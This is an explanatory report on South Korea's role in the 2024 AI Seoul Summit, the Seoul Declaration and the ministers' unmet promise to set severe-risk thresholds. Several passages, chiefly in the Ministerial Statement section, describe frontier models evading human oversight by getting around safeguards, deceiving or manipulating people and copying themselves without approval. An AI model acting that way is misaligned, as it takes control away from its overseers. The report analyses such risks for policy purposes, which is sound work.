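# South Korea's co-hosting of the 2024 AI Seoul Summit and the commitments made there

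## How South Korea came to co-host the summit

South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit, an international meeting on artificial intelligence, on 21 and 22 May 2024. It was the second in a series that Britain had started at Bletchley Park the previous November, and it produced four agreements. The leaders of ten countries and the European Union adopted a declaration and an annex on cooperation in AI safety science. The annex later led to a network of government testing bodies. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed a separate statement, and 16 AI companies promised to publish policies on how they would handle the most serious risks from their models.

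Seoul's name on these agreements is weak evidence that South Korea originated them. Britain co-chaired both formal sessions and had been working on the same subjects since before the Bletchley summit. This raises the question of how far the Seoul summit's results were a Korean initiative. It is also an open question whether they changed what AI developers and governments did.

### What happened at Bletchley Park

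On 1 and 2 November 2023, Rishi Sunak's British government hosted ministers, AI executives and researchers at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It mainly concerned frontier AI, meaning general-purpose AI models or systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. The Declaration's own definition was slightly wider and included some narrow systems with dangerous capabilities. The signatories warned that such models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either through deliberate misuse or because a system does not act as its makers intended. By the time of the Seoul summit, governments were discussing severe risks, meaning very large-scale harm, such as from a system that helps someone make chemical or biological weapons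 or one that evades human oversight.

The Bletchley summit also included practical measures, which the British government described to Parliament a week later in a written statement, *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (UK Parliament, 2023). Governments and leading companies agreed on a plan to test frontier models before and after release. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI pioneer, was to lead an international report on the state of the science. Britain launched what it called the world's first AI safety institute, a government-backed technical body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks. The United States announced its own institute the same week.

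The fourth item, company policies, matters most for what came later. Before the summit, Britain had published an overview of good safety practice and encouraged the leading developers to respond. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI published safety policies. This practice developed into the safety framework, a developer's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. Companies use different names for it, including "responsible scaling policy", "preparedness framework" and "frontier safety framework".

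Much of what governments and companies agreed in Seoul had therefore already been outlined six months earlier in Britain, mostly at British urging. The ideas that Britain launched in 2023 were still British in origin, even when fuller versions were signed in Seoul.

### From "mini virtual summit" to AI Seoul Summit

The Bletchley Declaration ends with the hope of meeting again in 2024 but does not name a host. Michelle Donelan, the British technology minister, announced the next hosts in her opening remarks on 1 November. A Reuters dispatch in The Korea Times, *Korea, France to host next two AI Safety Summits* (2023), reported that South Korea would host a summit in six months and France would host one in a year. The UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023) described the Korean event more modestly, saying that Korea had "agreed to co-host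 a mini virtual summit on AI" and that France would then host the next in-person summit. The office of the Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, confirmed the plan the same day. The Korea Times' *Yoon to attend global AI Safety Summit by videoconference* (2023) described the event as a check on progress before the second conference a year later.

In November 2023, "second conference" referred to the summit in France, and the Korean event had no number in the series. *MSIT announces the results of the Ministry's attendance* (2023), a release from Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT posted by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, described the Korean event as a teleconference. It was organised as an "interim review" of the follow-up to Bletchley and would also discuss the agenda for the second summit. Yet the government presented the call to the Korean public as something more important. The same release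 carried a headline about Korea "becoming a global leader in normative discussions on AI", and the science minister, Lee Jong-ho, spoke of his country taking centre stage.

The event then grew to fit that description. The Asia Business Daily's *'AI Seoul Summit' to be Held* traced its name from "mini virtual summit" to the science ministry's "AI Safety Meeting" and then to the title the two governments settled on, the AI Seoul Summit. They announced it jointly in April 2024, in the UK government's *UK and Republic of Korea to build on legacy of Bletchley Park* (2024). The format had also changed. Leaders would still meet by video, but ministers would now travel to Seoul. The announcement does not explain who wanted either change. The new title added the Korean capital and dropped the word "safety", in keeping with an agenda that had expanded to include innovation and inclusivity.

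The delay of the French summit also helped. France had been due to host in late 2024, but by the eve of the Seoul meeting the Korean press was reporting that the French summit would be held in early 2025. That left the Seoul meeting, originally planned as an interim review, as the only summit of 2024.

### Who offered the role to whom

No announcement by either government in November 2023 names the side that proposed the arrangement. What remains is circumstantial.

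The British press release and statement to Parliament both say that Korea "agreed" to co-host, which suggests that Britain made the offer. Britain also had a motive to find hosts, since it could announce further summits on Bletchley's opening morning only if other countries were already willing to hold them. In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a British think tank, counted the promise of those summits among Bletchley's concrete results (Gill, 2023).

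Daum's *Korea, Britain to co-host global AI safety summit this week* reported that Wang Yun-jong, a South Korean deputy national security adviser, said the day before the summit that hosting it showed the world had recognised Yoon's digital initiatives and the strength of Korean technology firms. That may well be part of why Britain wanted Korea. But a presidential office would be expected to say this just before its own summit, and the statement does not show which country first proposed co-hosting.

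The two countries had close relations at the time. Yoon paid a state visit to Britain later in November 2023, during which the two governments announced a new accord and a set of science and technology deals. The UK government's *Landmark sci-tech deal with the Republic of Korea* linked these deals to the two governments' preparations for the next AI summit. The visit makes the partnership less surprising, but it does not show who suggested it.

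*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet et al., 2025) is the most informed later account, but it is no more specific. The memo describes the choice of hosts as an "ad hoc process" and gives Seoul as its example of joint hosting. Henry de Zoete, one of its main co-authors, had been Sunak's adviser on AI. On balance, it seems more likely that Britain made an offer and Korea accepted, but this is an inference from wording and motive.

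The preparations, by contrast, are partly on record, and they show that Britain took an active part. The April announcement said that Britain had appointed de Zoete and Imran Shafi, the director of AI policy at the British technology ministry, to lead its work on the summit. The Oxford Martin School's staff profile of de Zoete calls him the UK's "co-lead negotiator ('sherpa')" for Seoul. A sherpa is the official who negotiates a summit's outcome on a leader's behalf.

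### What Korea wanted from it

Yoon had been calling for new digital rules for more than a year before Bletchley. He did so in New York in September 2022 and at the Sorbonne in Paris in June 2023. His government put the idea in writing in September 2023 with the Digital Bill of Rights, a charter of national principles for the digital age built on freedom, fairness, safety, innovation and solidarity.

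According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Yoon warns that disinformation can threaten freedom at AI Safety Summit* (2023), Yoon presented the charter to the leaders at Bletchley by video link from Seoul, focusing on the dangers of a widening digital divide and disinformation that could damage elections. His emphasis differed from that of the British hosts, who had built the summit around misuse of the most powerful models and loss of control over them, although the Bletchley Declaration also mentions disinformation. Six months later, in *Opening Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the AI Seoul Summit*, Yoon (2024) returned to both concerns, this time with deepfakes as the example, and again cited the charter's five principles.

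Korea also wanted a new international organisation for AI under the United Nations. Lee called for one at Bletchley, according to The Korea Times' *Korea calls for AI reliability at global summit* (2023), and Yoon promised to actively support it. Seoul planned to advance the idea at its own conference, the AI Global Forum. In its announcement from Bletchley, Britain did not go as far and spoke of complementing existing work at the UN, the G7 and other bodies.

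The two hosts were closer on regulation. Lee told the Bletchley meeting that governments should secure safety "within the scope that does not hinder the development of AI technology", and the science ministry reported that its delegation had argued for minimal regulation in meetings with other governments. The Bletchley Declaration also asks countries to consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach. South Korea's preference for light regulation was therefore hardly distinctive, and its presence in a later text would not show that a Korean wrote it.

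National standing was another motive. Park Sang-wook, Yoon's senior secretary for science and technology, told reporters on 20 May that leadership in AI norms would help lay the ground for Korea to become an "AI G3" country, one of the top three in the world, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Presidential Office*. Korea also had industrial interests. Semiconductors are a Korean strength, and at Bletchley Lee had promoted low-power AI chips as an answer to AI's electricity use. His delegation had also used its bilateral meetings there to ask for votes for Busan's bid to host the 2030 World Expo.

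None of these aims required anything of companies building frontier AI. But in its release, the science ministry did mention two measures that bore directly on frontier safety, a framework for safety testing and a research institute for AI safety. It described both as new topics that had emerged from Bletchley and promised to study them carefully. By the ministry's account, Korea was taking up the technical safety agenda from the British summit while bringing its own ideas about norms, fairness and growth.

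In a joint newspaper article on the eve of the May 2024 summit, Yoon and Sunak wrote that they would ask companies "to do more to show how they assess and respond to risk". This request is close to what the companies later pledged, but the article doesn't show which government had the idea.

### The two days and the guest list

The leaders met online on the evening of 21 May, Korean time, with Yoon and Sunak as chairs. The session lasted an hour and 42 minutes, according to *Prime Minister Kishida's Participation in the AI Seoul Summit Leaders' Session*, from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, and Kishida took part through a recorded message. This format left little room to negotiate a declaration. Park had said the day before that the participating countries were still consulting on the wording, so officials did the drafting in the weeks and hours before the session.

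The hosts invited the leaders of the G7 countries, Singapore and Australia to this session, along with the heads of the UN, the EU and the OECD, as Nam (2024) reported in *AI Seoul Summit to explore ideas on safety, innovation, inclusivity*. They also invited large AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon and the Korean firms Samsung and Naver. The companies were to report how they were keeping their Bletchley promises.

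The ministers met in person the following afternoon at the Korea Institute of Science and Technology in Seoul, for a little over three hours. Lee and Donelan chaired the session, which their ministries ran jointly. The official programme in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists two parts. One dealt with AI safety, including the work of the safety institutes and Bengio's interim report. The other, on "sustainability and resilience", covered energy use, jobs and misinformation, which were much closer to the concerns Korea had raised at Bletchley. The Korean foreign ministry held the AI Global Forum at the same venue that day.

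The programme refers to representatives from 30 countries, but the official list of participants, which the UK government published alongside it, includes only 20 governments. The larger figure seems to be the number of countries taking part in Bengio's report, so 20 is the safer figure for attendance. Only the United States had more companies on the list than Korea, which had Samsung Electronics, Naver, LG AI Research and SK Telecom.

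China was on that list too, but the hosts had invited it only to the ministers' session. A Korean presidential official explained that the hosts had discussed invitations mainly among those who attended the Bletchley summit. The official may have meant the leaders' part of that summit, since China had been at Bletchley and had endorsed its declaration. *The AI Seoul Summit* (2024), an overview from the Washington think tank CSIS, supports this reading. It says Seoul followed Bletchley's invitation list, "including inviting China to only the ministerial meeting". Korea seems to have kept a British arrangement, so the guest list is poor evidence of any Korean policy towards Beijing.

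The Seoul summit was smaller than the one at Bletchley. In *Reflections on the Seoul AI Summit*, a researcher at IFOW, a British institute on the future of work, complained that companies had sent legal representatives rather than the top executives who went to Bletchley, and that civil society was barely present. The official list of participants has nine universities, research bodies and civil-society groups, and 18 names from industry. CSIS agreed that attendance was down but thought this natural for an event billed as a mini summit.

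### How to tell whether an outcome was Korean

With two hosts, two sets of negotiators and an agenda partly inherited from Bletchley, "Korean" can mean several things. Four questions pull them apart:

- Who proposed it? The best evidence is a speech, draft or announcement with a date on it, earlier than anyone else's.
- Who wrote it? Here the names of negotiators and drafters count, as does wording that matches one government's earlier texts.
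- Who ran it or paid for it? Chairing a session, providing a venue and funding an institute all belong under this heading, and they are usually the easiest to document.
- Who kept it going? After the delegates have gone home, this comes down to staff, budgets, further meetings and laws.

A government can fund and host an initiative that another government proposed, or become its most reliable supporter. For example, Britain probably proposed the hosting arrangement for the Seoul summit, Britain and South Korea ran it together, and France was to continue the series.

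## The Seoul Declaration and the wider agenda

The Seoul Declaration, which the leaders adopted at their video session, is the summit's best-known text and also its least specific. It runs to nine paragraphs, which the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) prints in full. Paragraph by paragraph, the leaders undertook the following:

| Paragraph | What the leaders did | What it obliges anyone to do |
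|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Affirm" their dedication to cooperation and dialogue on AI | Nothing |
| 2 | "Recognize" that safety, innovation and inclusivity are inter-related goals | Nothing, though it sets priorities for later talks |
| 3 | "Recognise" that different countries' AI rules should work together; continue to support a G7 code of conduct; "note" the Commitments | No new duty for governments or companies |
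| 4 | "Support" efforts to create or expand AI safety institutes; "strive" to promote research cooperation; "welcome" the Statement of Intent | An effort to cooperate, with no duty to found or fund an institute |
| 5 | "Call for" more cooperation on human rights, development and digital divides | Nothing specific |
| 6 | "Advocate" risk-based policies that also serve creativity, diversity and the environment | No law and no deadline |
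| 7 | "Affirm" the value of working with companies, academics and civil society; promise to include them in discussions | Wider conversations |
| 8 | "Aim" to work through the UN, the G7, the OECD and other bodies; "welcome" several of their texts | An aim |
| 9 | "Look forward" to the next summit, in France | Nothing |

The leaders say what they "will" do only in paragraph 7, and it would be hard to prove that any of them broke that promise. The text has no budget, no timetable for the signatories and no procedure for checking on them.

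Paragraph 4 comes closest to real action, since safety institutes cost money. But the leaders supported "existing and ongoing efforts", so a government with no plans for an institute did not have to make any. They also left the type of institution open by including research programmes and "supervisory bodies". This suited the European Union, which had set up an AI Office under its AI Act and, according to CSIS, had suggested that the office could do the job of a safety institute.

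The leaders also "welcome" the Statement of Intent, their own annex on safety science, but only "note" the companies' pledge. Noting a document acknowledges it without endorsing its contents. The wording may differ only because governments were not parties to the pledge.

### How it differs from the Bletchley Declaration

At Bletchley, governments named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern and said that developers of unusually powerful systems had a strong responsibility to test those systems. In Seoul, the leaders referred to "the broad range of risks from AI" without naming any of them. They used the word "frontier" twice, once in the title of the companies' pledge, compared with eight times in the Bletchley text.

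The language is weaker too. The Bletchley Declaration uses "resolve" four times, for example in a commitment to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety. The Seoul Declaration never uses the word. Its "strive to promote cooperation" is weaker than "resolve to support", although the Bletchley resolutions had no deadlines either.

The Bletchley signatories accepted that national approaches might differ. The Seoul leaders went further on this point and wanted those approaches to be interoperable, meaning that a company or regulator should be able to work across several countries' rules without starting again in each. In *Opening Remarks* to the AI Global Forum the next day, South Korea's foreign minister, Cho (2024), reasoned that a patchwork of rules makes compliance harder for industry and leaves people unsure how the law protects their civic rights.

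Yoon also said in his closing remarks that the Declaration had raised Bletchley's ministerial-level agreement to the level of leaders, according to Asia Business Daily's *President Yoon*. This is partly fair, but many of the same leaders, or their deputies, had already met on the second day at Bletchley and produced a more concrete outcome. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the governments there recognised their growing role in ensuring that outside experts evaluate frontier models before and after release. They also planned to invest in their own capacity to run such tests. That document was a chair's statement, Britain's summary of the discussion, so the leaders did not have to adopt it line by line. They adopted a joint text six months later but left the testing out of the main document.

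### Why ten countries and the EU

The Seoul Declaration lists ten countries, compared with 28 at Bletchley, because it was a text for the leaders' session, to which the hosts had invited only a small group. Britain had gathered the same ten countries and the EU for its leaders' session at Bletchley, so the shorter list does not indicate a collapse in support. The other Bletchley countries could join the Ministerial Statement the next day.

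The short list probably affected the wording. In paragraph 5 the leaders promise to protect "democratic values" and the rule of law. Neither phrase is in the Bletchley Declaration, which China endorsed, and both are easier to agree on without China in the session.

### Where "safety, innovation and inclusivity" came from

Yoon had most of the formula before Bletchley. His Digital Bill of Rights included safety and innovation, and its principles of fairness and solidarity are close to what the Seoul text calls inclusivity. He combined these ideas at Bletchley. Korea JoongAng Daily reported that he said AI should not threaten individual or social safety, everyone should have fair opportunities for "competition and innovation", and all of society should share the benefits equally. He was describing what he wanted from digital technology in general and did not propose an agenda for the next summit.

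The three themes were part of the agenda by April 2024, when the UK government announced the summit. The leaders' session already had its final title, which ended "towards an Innovative and Inclusive Future". In the announcement, the British minister Michelle Donelan spoke about AI safety, while the Korean minister Lee Jong-ho hoped for cooperation "on not only AI safety but also AI innovation and inclusion".

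The UK government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024* has a similar imbalance. It first states that discussions "will focus on AI safety" and then lists safety, innovation and inclusivity as three critical priorities. The aim was to develop a roadmap for safety but only to "emphasise the importance" of promoting innovation.

Korean officials were much keener on the addition. At the presidential briefing on 20 May, Wang Yun-jong said the summit would "expand the agenda to include innovation and inclusivity, on top of safety", Daum reported. According to Nam, he also predicted that the leaders' agreement would probably name all three as vital to realising AI's potential. Officials were still negotiating the wording that day, so they seem to have settled the three themes before the rest of the text. Song Sang-hoon, a director general at the science ministry, claimed more ownership of the themes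 for Korea. "We will present the three major goals of AI governance" to the international community, he said in Asia Business Daily's *One Day Before the 'AI Seoul Summit'*.

Sunak also endorsed the formula. In a joint newspaper article published the same day, he and Yoon called "innovation, safety and inclusivity" fundamental priorities. In extracts quoted in Edgar's *South Korea and UK Co-Host AI Summit This Week*, they also warned of deliberate misuse and admitted that they were "still learning where these risks may emerge".

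Yoon defined safety, innovation and inclusivity when he opened the leaders' session. Safety meant limiting AI's negative effects to protect society's well-being and preserve democracy. This was a broader idea of safety than the one at Bletchley, though Yoon did not mention biological weapons or systems that escape control. Innovation meant "free and open research and development" as a source of growth, and inclusivity meant that people should benefit wherever they live and whatever they earn.

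MLex's *AI Seoul Summit participants adopt Seoul Declaration, pledge commitment to responsible AI* (2024), a regulatory news service's summary of the Korean presidential statement, describes Yoon as "proposing" the three values in this speech. He cannot have been proposing them for the first time, because they had been in the summit's publicity for weeks. The UK government's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes* opens with the institutes, quotes Sunak on them and mentions the three values only briefly, near the end.

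Korea therefore probably pushed for the wider agenda and Britain agreed to it. Britain would have had to concede little, since the April announcement called innovation "a particular focus" of British AI policy and the Bletchley Declaration had already mentioned innovation and the digital divide. In Seoul, the leaders went further and treated both as goals alongside safety.

### Which words were Korean

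Much of the rest of the Declaration drew on other initiatives, which the leaders often named. The code of conduct in paragraph 3 comes from the Hiroshima Process, a 2023 G7 initiative that produced guidelines for developers of advanced AI. Seven of the ten countries that signed in Seoul are G7 members, though South Korea is not. In paragraph 8, the leaders welcomed the updated AI principles of the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, and a UN General Assembly resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems. They used the same three adjectives in paragraph 3. The support for safety institutes in paragraph 4 builds on the first such bodies, which Britain and the United States had set up.

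The wording most likely to have come from Korea is in paragraph 5, where the leaders said they wanted to "bridge AI and digital divides between and within countries". The day before, according to The Asia Business Daily, Park Sang-wook told reporters that Korea would stress AI and digital divides "between classes and countries" and that the results would go into the declaration. But the link to Korea is limited, because the Bletchley signatories had already written of "bridging the digital divide". Park also wanted a "free and open AI innovation ecosystem", but in paragraph 6 the leaders called for "safe, innovative and inclusive AI ecosystems", without the words "free and open".

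Paragraph 6 also promotes cultural and linguistic diversity, which matters commercially to Korean firms that build Korean-language models. According to Daum's *Global leaders vow to promote safe, inclusive AI at Seoul summit* (2024), Lee Hae-jin, the founder of the Korean internet company Naver, used the leaders' session to call for a variety of models that understand regional cultures. But that session adopted the text, so his remarks came too late to influence it, and Britain highlighted the same passage in its press release.

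Yoon's office said the summit would consolidate Korea's Digital Bill of Rights, the UN resolution and the Hiroshima process. The Seoul Declaration cites the UN resolution and the Hiroshima process but not the Digital Bill of Rights. It also omits Yoon's New York and Paris initiatives and the new UN organisation for AI that Korea had called for at Bletchley. On that proposal's subject, the leaders said only that they looked forward to the final report of the UN's advisory body.

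### Did the wider agenda dilute the summit?

Many international bodies already discussed AI's benefits, fairness and contribution to development, and the leaders listed six of them in paragraph 8. The Bletchley summit was different because governments met to discuss severe risks from the most advanced models, and critics of the Seoul agenda thought this focus was worth protecting. They feared that if the new series covered everything, it would become another general forum and spend less time on severe risks, which no other forum was handling. Allen and Adamson, writing for CSIS in May 2024, thought the criticism had "some merit".

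The Declaration supports the critics' view. It gives no indication that governments were worried about AI-assisted weapons or loss of control.

The criticism fits the summit's other texts much less well. The Statement of Intent is entirely about safety science. The companies' pledge concerns severe risks, and the ministers described those risks in more detail than anyone had at Bletchley. Safety therefore stayed on the programme, although the extra topics took over the leaders' main text and the work on severe risks went into an annex, a company pledge and a ministers' statement. CSIS made a similar case for the summit based on its results, citing the spread of safety institutes and the agreement that they would cooperate.

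Another defence of the wider agenda is that it kept more states engaged. Most countries have no company building frontier AI, so they have little to contribute to a discussion of how to test it, but they have an interest in who gets access to it and who profits from it. Yoon's office made a related argument, saying that adding innovation and inclusion had made the summit the only leaders' forum on "comprehensive AI governance".

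The attendance gives this defence little support. The leaders' session had the same ten countries and the EU as before. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024), which reprints the texts from both days, lists 27 countries for the ministers' session, compared with 28 at Bletchley. Brazil, China and Ireland had endorsed the Bletchley text but were not on the Seoul list, although the EU, which includes Ireland, signed as a bloc. Mexico and New Zealand were new. Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and Indonesia, the kind of countries that a promise of inclusivity might be expected to attract, had all joined at Bletchley, when the main subject was safety.

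The wider agenda did not create much excitement beforehand either. The hosts published it in April. Late that month, IAPP's *Second global AI Safety Summit drawing less global interest* (2024), a note from an association of privacy professionals, relayed a Reuters report that Canada and the Netherlands had declined their invitations and that EU and US officials were unsure about coming. Justin Trudeau, the Canadian prime minister, later took part in the leaders' session, and Canada and the Netherlands both signed the ministers' text. Their reasons are unclear, and the leaders' session was a video call, which is easy to join whatever the subject. Some governments might have stayed away from a summit devoted purely to safety, but the numbers can't show this.

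The promise of inclusivity did not satisfy everyone it was meant for. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit review* reported that experts and civil society groups welcomed the cooperation on safety research but still questioned who was being included and which risks were being prioritized.

French officials told CSIS that safety would be only one of five topics at the next summit, which they had renamed the AI Action Summit. France had its own reasons for the change, and there is no sign that it needed Seoul as a precedent. But the Seoul summit had already dropped "safety" from its title and given two other goals equal status, which made it harder to object when France went further.

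### How Korean was the Declaration?

Korea probably proposed the three-part agenda. The dated evidence runs from Yoon's remarks at Bletchley to Lee's in April, and British ministers showed less interest in the additions. It is unclear which host first suggested a leaders' declaration, because neither announced it.

Britain's sherpa and officials from the other participating governments jointly negotiated the wording, and a good part of the content came from the G7 and the UN. The published text has British "recognise" and American "recognize" in the same paragraph, which is consistent with several drafters but does not identify any of them. Ramage (2024), in *Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit*, called Korea "an important facilitator" of international discussions on AI. He was writing for the Korea Economic Institute of America, which has registered in the United States as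 an agent of a Korean public research body. The institute had no reason to play down Korea's role, yet he described a role well short of authorship.

Yoon and Sunak ran the session together, and Korea gave the text its name.

Korea has done the most to keep the Declaration's themes alive. In September 2024 the South Korean presidential office presented the three principles as the result of work that began with Yoon's New York Initiative in 2022. His successor, Lee Jae Myung, returned to the inclusivity theme in November 2025, telling Asia-Pacific leaders that Korea would bring about a society in which all of humanity benefits equally from technological progress, according to Financial News' *President Lee* (2025). It is hard to credit the Declaration with this, since Korea had been making the same argument before the summit. It is also hard to identify anything the other signatories did because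 they had signed, since they could keep their commitments without changing any policy.

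## The Ministerial Statement and the promised risk thresholds

On the summit's second day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed on a statement that is longer than the Seoul Declaration and more specific about severe risks. In the version published by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, the main sections follow the summit's agenda of safety, innovation and inclusivity, and much of the language is as noncommittal as the leaders' ("recognize", "encourage", "seek to"). Near the end, however, the ministers said they planned to identify thresholds for severe risks from frontier AI and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

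By late 2026 there was still no sign that governments had agreed on any.

### What the ministers agreed

In paragraph 1.2, the ministers accepted responsibility for establishing frameworks to manage the risks of frontier AI in their own countries. They also saw a growing role for themselves in promoting credible outside evaluations of models developed there, and acknowledged a part in identifying thresholds, alongside companies, academics and civil society. A threshold is a level of capability or risk, set in advance, beyond which a developer must add safeguards or stop. The ministers listed factors that an assessment might include, such as what a model can do and tends to do, how well its safeguards withstand attack, where companies deploy it and how many people it reaches. They did not choose a single measure for defining a threshold.

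Paragraphs 1.3 and 1.4 describe two severe risks. The first is a model that could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, or the means of delivering them. This wording doesn't cover a government using AI in its own weapons programme, although the ministers did reaffirm the treaties that ban such weapons. The second risk is a model that evades human oversight, for example by getting around its safeguards, manipulating or deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without explicit human approval. The ministers wrote of a "capability or propensity" to do these things, which covers how a model tends to behave as well as what it can do.

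These two paragraphs are more precise than anything in the Bletchley Declaration, but narrower. The ministers' list of severe risks omits AI-assisted cyberattacks, one of the Bletchley signatories' special concerns.

The promise is in paragraph W3, where the ministers planned to identify the thresholds at which risk "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations", and to define the capabilities that could create such a risk. A mitigation is a measure that lowers a risk, such as securing a model's weights. The ministers would do this work "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the French summit. On a strict reading, they could have kept this promise by circulating a discussion paper.

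Public accounts made the Ministerial Statement sound stronger than it was. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* announced that countries were agreeing "to develop shared risk thresholds", and The Independent wrote of "an internationally recognised threshold". Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines* went furthest, because a red line usually means something that no safeguard can make acceptable, whereas the ministers were looking for the point at which safeguards become necessary. The ministers also did not call the thresholds "shared" or say what should happen when a model crosses one.

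### How a government's threshold differs from a company's

The day before, 16 companies had promised to set thresholds of their own. When the summit closed, Britain's Michelle Donelan said companies would establish levels of risk "beyond which they won't release their models", while countries would work together "to set thresholds where risks become severe".

A government threshold would define a capability, such as giving an amateur real help in making a pathogen, as dangerous in any model. A company threshold marks the point at which one developer would find the danger intolerable and hold back its own model. Competitors can choose different thresholds, and each company can change its own later. Fran Bennett, the interim director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected to leaving the decision with companies. According to TechRepublic, she wanted institutions that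 could "draw the line from the perspective of the people affected". *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats the ministers' promise as a sign that governments were willing to challenge limits that the industry had set for itself.

Most experts seem to want neither companies nor governments to set thresholds alone. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 specialists, mostly from the OECD's network of AI experts, to rate 98 statements, and 166 took part. On a scale from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), having companies alone set thresholds scored -1.43, the lowest of all, while governments alone scored -0.42. Panels that also included academics, civil society and affected people scored 1.08. The researchers didn't ask whether thresholds were a good idea, and they call the results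 suggestive rather than authoritative.

Schuett and colleagues also separated four kinds of threshold that people often run together:

| Kind | What it measures | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Risk threshold | How likely a harm is, and how bad | No reliable way to estimate either |
| Capability threshold | What a model can do, and which mitigations would be adequate | Tests are limited, and nobody is sure which mitigations are enough |
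| Compute threshold | How much computing power went into training | Easy to measure, but a poor guide to risk |
| Red line | Capabilities that are unacceptable whatever the mitigations | No agreed definition |

The ministers had promised work on the first two, which are also the hardest to measure.

### Why agreement is hard

Aviation has mature risk thresholds. American regulators require that failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Regulators can check such a limit because aircraft have long records. At a meeting described in the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, participants pointed out that frontier models are new, keep changing and have many uses, so there is little data for estimating the odds of a disaster. Others replied that the nuclear industry was also new when it began discussing thresholds.

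Companies have mostly chosen capability thresholds because capabilities are easier to test than the probability of a catastrophe. But Koessler and colleagues (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, warned that it was unclear whether capability thresholds keep risk at an acceptable level. Finding out requires working out how a given capability leads to a given amount of harm, and experts disagree on how to do that. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) criticises phrases such as "meaningful uplift" in biological weapons work because they identify the right danger but give no number that anyone could enforce. The ministers' phrase "meaningfully assist" also lacks such a number.

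Computing power avoids this problem, and governments had already used it to set thresholds. The EU's AI Act applies extra rules to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and an American executive order, since rescinded, used 10²⁶. Each threshold came from a single jurisdiction, and both identify models that need a closer look. The experts in the OECD survey largely agreed that computing power alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable.

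Better measurement would not settle the matter, because governments would still have to decide how much risk to accept. Members of an OECD expert group said in November 2024 that researchers can study the level of a risk, but that tolerance of it is a value judgement (OECD, 2025). The survey respondents had no clear favourite among the ways of making that judgement. Expert opinion, limits borrowed from other industries and cost-benefit analysis all scored about 0.6. Respondents were also evenly split on whether a company should be barred from releasing any system that exceeds a risk threshold. If specialists are this divided, 27 governments would be unlikely to agree quickly, especially since a few of them gain tax revenue from frontier developers, while the rest would share the danger without much of the profit.

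The statement that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set had the second-highest score in the survey (1.54), and respondents worried almost as much that companies would play down risks to stay under a threshold. Private-sector respondents were much less supportive than the others of notifying an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold (0.5 against 1.33). They also leaned slightly against using compute thresholds to select models for further scrutiny, which the others favoured.

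Governments with leading AI companies are similarly tempted to avoid strict thresholds, because a strict threshold puts them at a disadvantage if their rivals do not adopt it. China, a major rival of the United States in AI, was not part of the agreement.

### The nine months before Paris

The most visible follow-up came from the OECD, which opened a public consultation on 26 July 2024. The announcement, *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems*, listed the Seoul promises among the reasons for the consultation. Forty-five people had responded by the time the consultation closed on 1 October. An expert survey ran from mid-September to mid-October.

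The organisers presented early results to the expert group on 14 November. The group was interested but cautious. Some members questioned whether a threshold was always the right tool, since it makes most sense where danger rises sharply past a certain point, as with a speed limit. The group also heard a proposal for a 2025 project on red lines in high-risk industries. One expert called it timely, but the group settled on writing scenarios of how AI might develop.

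The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, proposed a plan that the ministers could have adopted. In CFG's *AI risk thresholds*, Bengüsu Özcan argued that countries should start with rough thresholds and improve them. Models would count as particularly risky if they could replicate themselves, alter their own code or help someone synthesise a biological agent, or if they were trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. She noted that regulators in radiology and food safety had relied on expert consensus when they lacked experimental data. Her proposal addresses the complaint about measurement fairly well, because the first thresholds would be provisional, but it does much less to address the conflicts of interest.

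On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, the OECD and Britain's AI safety institute held a two-hour session on risk thresholds at a university outside Paris. The OECD's programme, *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025), cites the Seoul ambition and names speakers from Google DeepMind, Meta, the EU's AI Office, the British institute and the OECD's nuclear agency. None of them represented a Korean body. The organisers reported that developers were converging on similar categories: weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity and autonomy. But the meeting left open how to measure risks and what to do when a model crosses a threshold, and it ended with an invitation to email ideas to the British technology ministry.

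This was useful preparation, but it consisted of research and discussion rather than the proposals the ministers had promised to work towards. They had not named a lead country or a drafting group, or set a budget. Governments may have exchanged drafts in private, but if so, the drafts produced no result at the Paris summit.

### What the Paris summit's statement included

The Paris statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published in full, does not mention thresholds. The signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety and noted "the voluntary commitments launched there". They promised to keep working on transparency and on AI's risks to information. They did not return to chemical or biological weapons or to systems that evade human control.

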